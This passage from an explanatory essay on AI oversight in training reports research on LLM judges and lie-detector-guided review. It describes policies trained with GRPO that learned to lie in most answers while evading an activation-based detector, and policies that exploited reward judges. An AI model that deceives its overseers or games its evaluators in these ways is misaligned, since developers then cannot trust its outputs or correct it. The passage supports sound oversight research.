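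For programs, the equivalent is to run the code. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute their judge's overconfidence about code to edge cases that it misses when it only reads the code. Recalibrating the judge with 100 labeled programs cut its average calibration error from 14 to 9 points, but that only makes its confidence estimates more accurate. For tasks that have neither references nor tests, other options include debate and having the judge commit to its own answer first, with the limits described earlier.

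### Sending suspicious answers to a costlier reviewer

A developer who can't afford expert review of every answer can reserve it for the suspicious ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, tested this by using lie detectors to select answers for expert review.

The dataset has 65,000 examples, each containing some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie. The lie detector is a simple classifier that reads the original model's activations at its middle layer. Answers that it flags go to an expensive reviewer who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap one who prefers a lie that the detector missed. The researchers simulated both reviewers by giving a missed lie a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. The chance that a lie beats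 the truth in the training labels is then

e^(lie's reward) / (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward)),

or 73 percent for a missed lie and 12 percent for a caught one. These labels train a reward model, which then trains the policy. The most rewarding strategy is still to tell lies that the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) introduced the method in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* and found that policies trained with GRPO could lie in over 85 percent of their answers while evading the detector. GRPO produced honest policies instead if the detector caught enough lies or if a strong KL penalty kept the policy near an honest starting model. With DPO, which learns from existing answers and so explores less, deception stayed below 25 percent at realistic detector settings.

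The FAR.AI team then held the KL divergence near 0.15 nats and varied the model's size. With a detector set to catch 99 percent of the lies in the dataset, undetected lies fell from 34 percent of answers for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed a similar trend. The policy, reward model and detector grew together, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop.

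The remaining 14 percent is a reason to be cautious about accuracy measured on a fixed dataset. If the detector had still caught 99 percent of lies after training, undetected lies could have made up at most 1 percent of answers. The trained policy's lies must therefore have been much harder to detect than those in the dataset.

The amount of review work a lie detector creates depends on how often it flags honest answers. When set to catch 90 percent of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3 percent of honest Llama answers and 1.9 percent of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 4 to 14 percent for Llama and 43 to 67 percent for Qwen. For 100,000 honest Qwen answers, the first detector would cause about 1,900 unnecessary reviews, while each of the others would cause at least 43,000.

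Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to train the detector on varied data that matches the answers the policy will write. When false alarms are rare, a developer can skip the expensive reviewer during training and penalize every flagged answer, which worked about as well as using the reviewer. The test was artificial because the background facts always exposed the lie, so a model reading the text could have caught it. Reading activations would be more useful for lies that the text doesn't reveal, but the study didn't test those.

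### Should stronger overseers come first?

One argument for investing in stronger overseers first is that an evaluator's errors do the most damage late in training, and developers usually release a policy from near the end of a run. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger judges delayed that damage and usually raised peak performance. Developers can also use one good judge for many training runs. If Wang is right that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy, the judge won't lose its value as soon as a better policy arrives.

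Critics of this strategy reply that a larger judge often only delays the problem. Policies eventually exploited even Liu and colleagues' largest direct-scoring judge. A stronger judge may also make the same errors as the weaker one it replaces, and it can't correct motives that don't show in the outputs.

Both arguments are sound, but they support different conclusions. The experiments give good reason to expect that a stronger judge will produce a better policy when it can recognize errors that the current judge misses, but much less reason to trust a policy because a strong judge approves of it. I would buy the larger judge if it closes most of the gap to the ground-truth control, and otherwise spend the money on outside evidence. In either case, the developer should keep some checks, including tests of motive, out of the reward.

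The disagreement matters most for plans in which each generation of models supervises the next. If stronger overseers are the priority, a developer should use each new model as a judge before using it to train a successor, and slow down when the judge's on-policy error rate starts to rise. Nested oversight also depends on strong overseers.

If shared errors are the main danger, a chain of capable judges could pass the same blind spot from one generation to the next while every score improved. Chen and Pan's image generator shows on a small scale what can happen when a model supplies its own corrections. To catch such errors, each generation would need new evidence from outside the chain, such as experiments, executed tests or expert review, and the cost of that evidence could limit how fast new generations can safely be trained. Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest keeping an early,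 trusted checkpoint to restart from, because a better evaluator may not undo what a model has already learned from a worse one.
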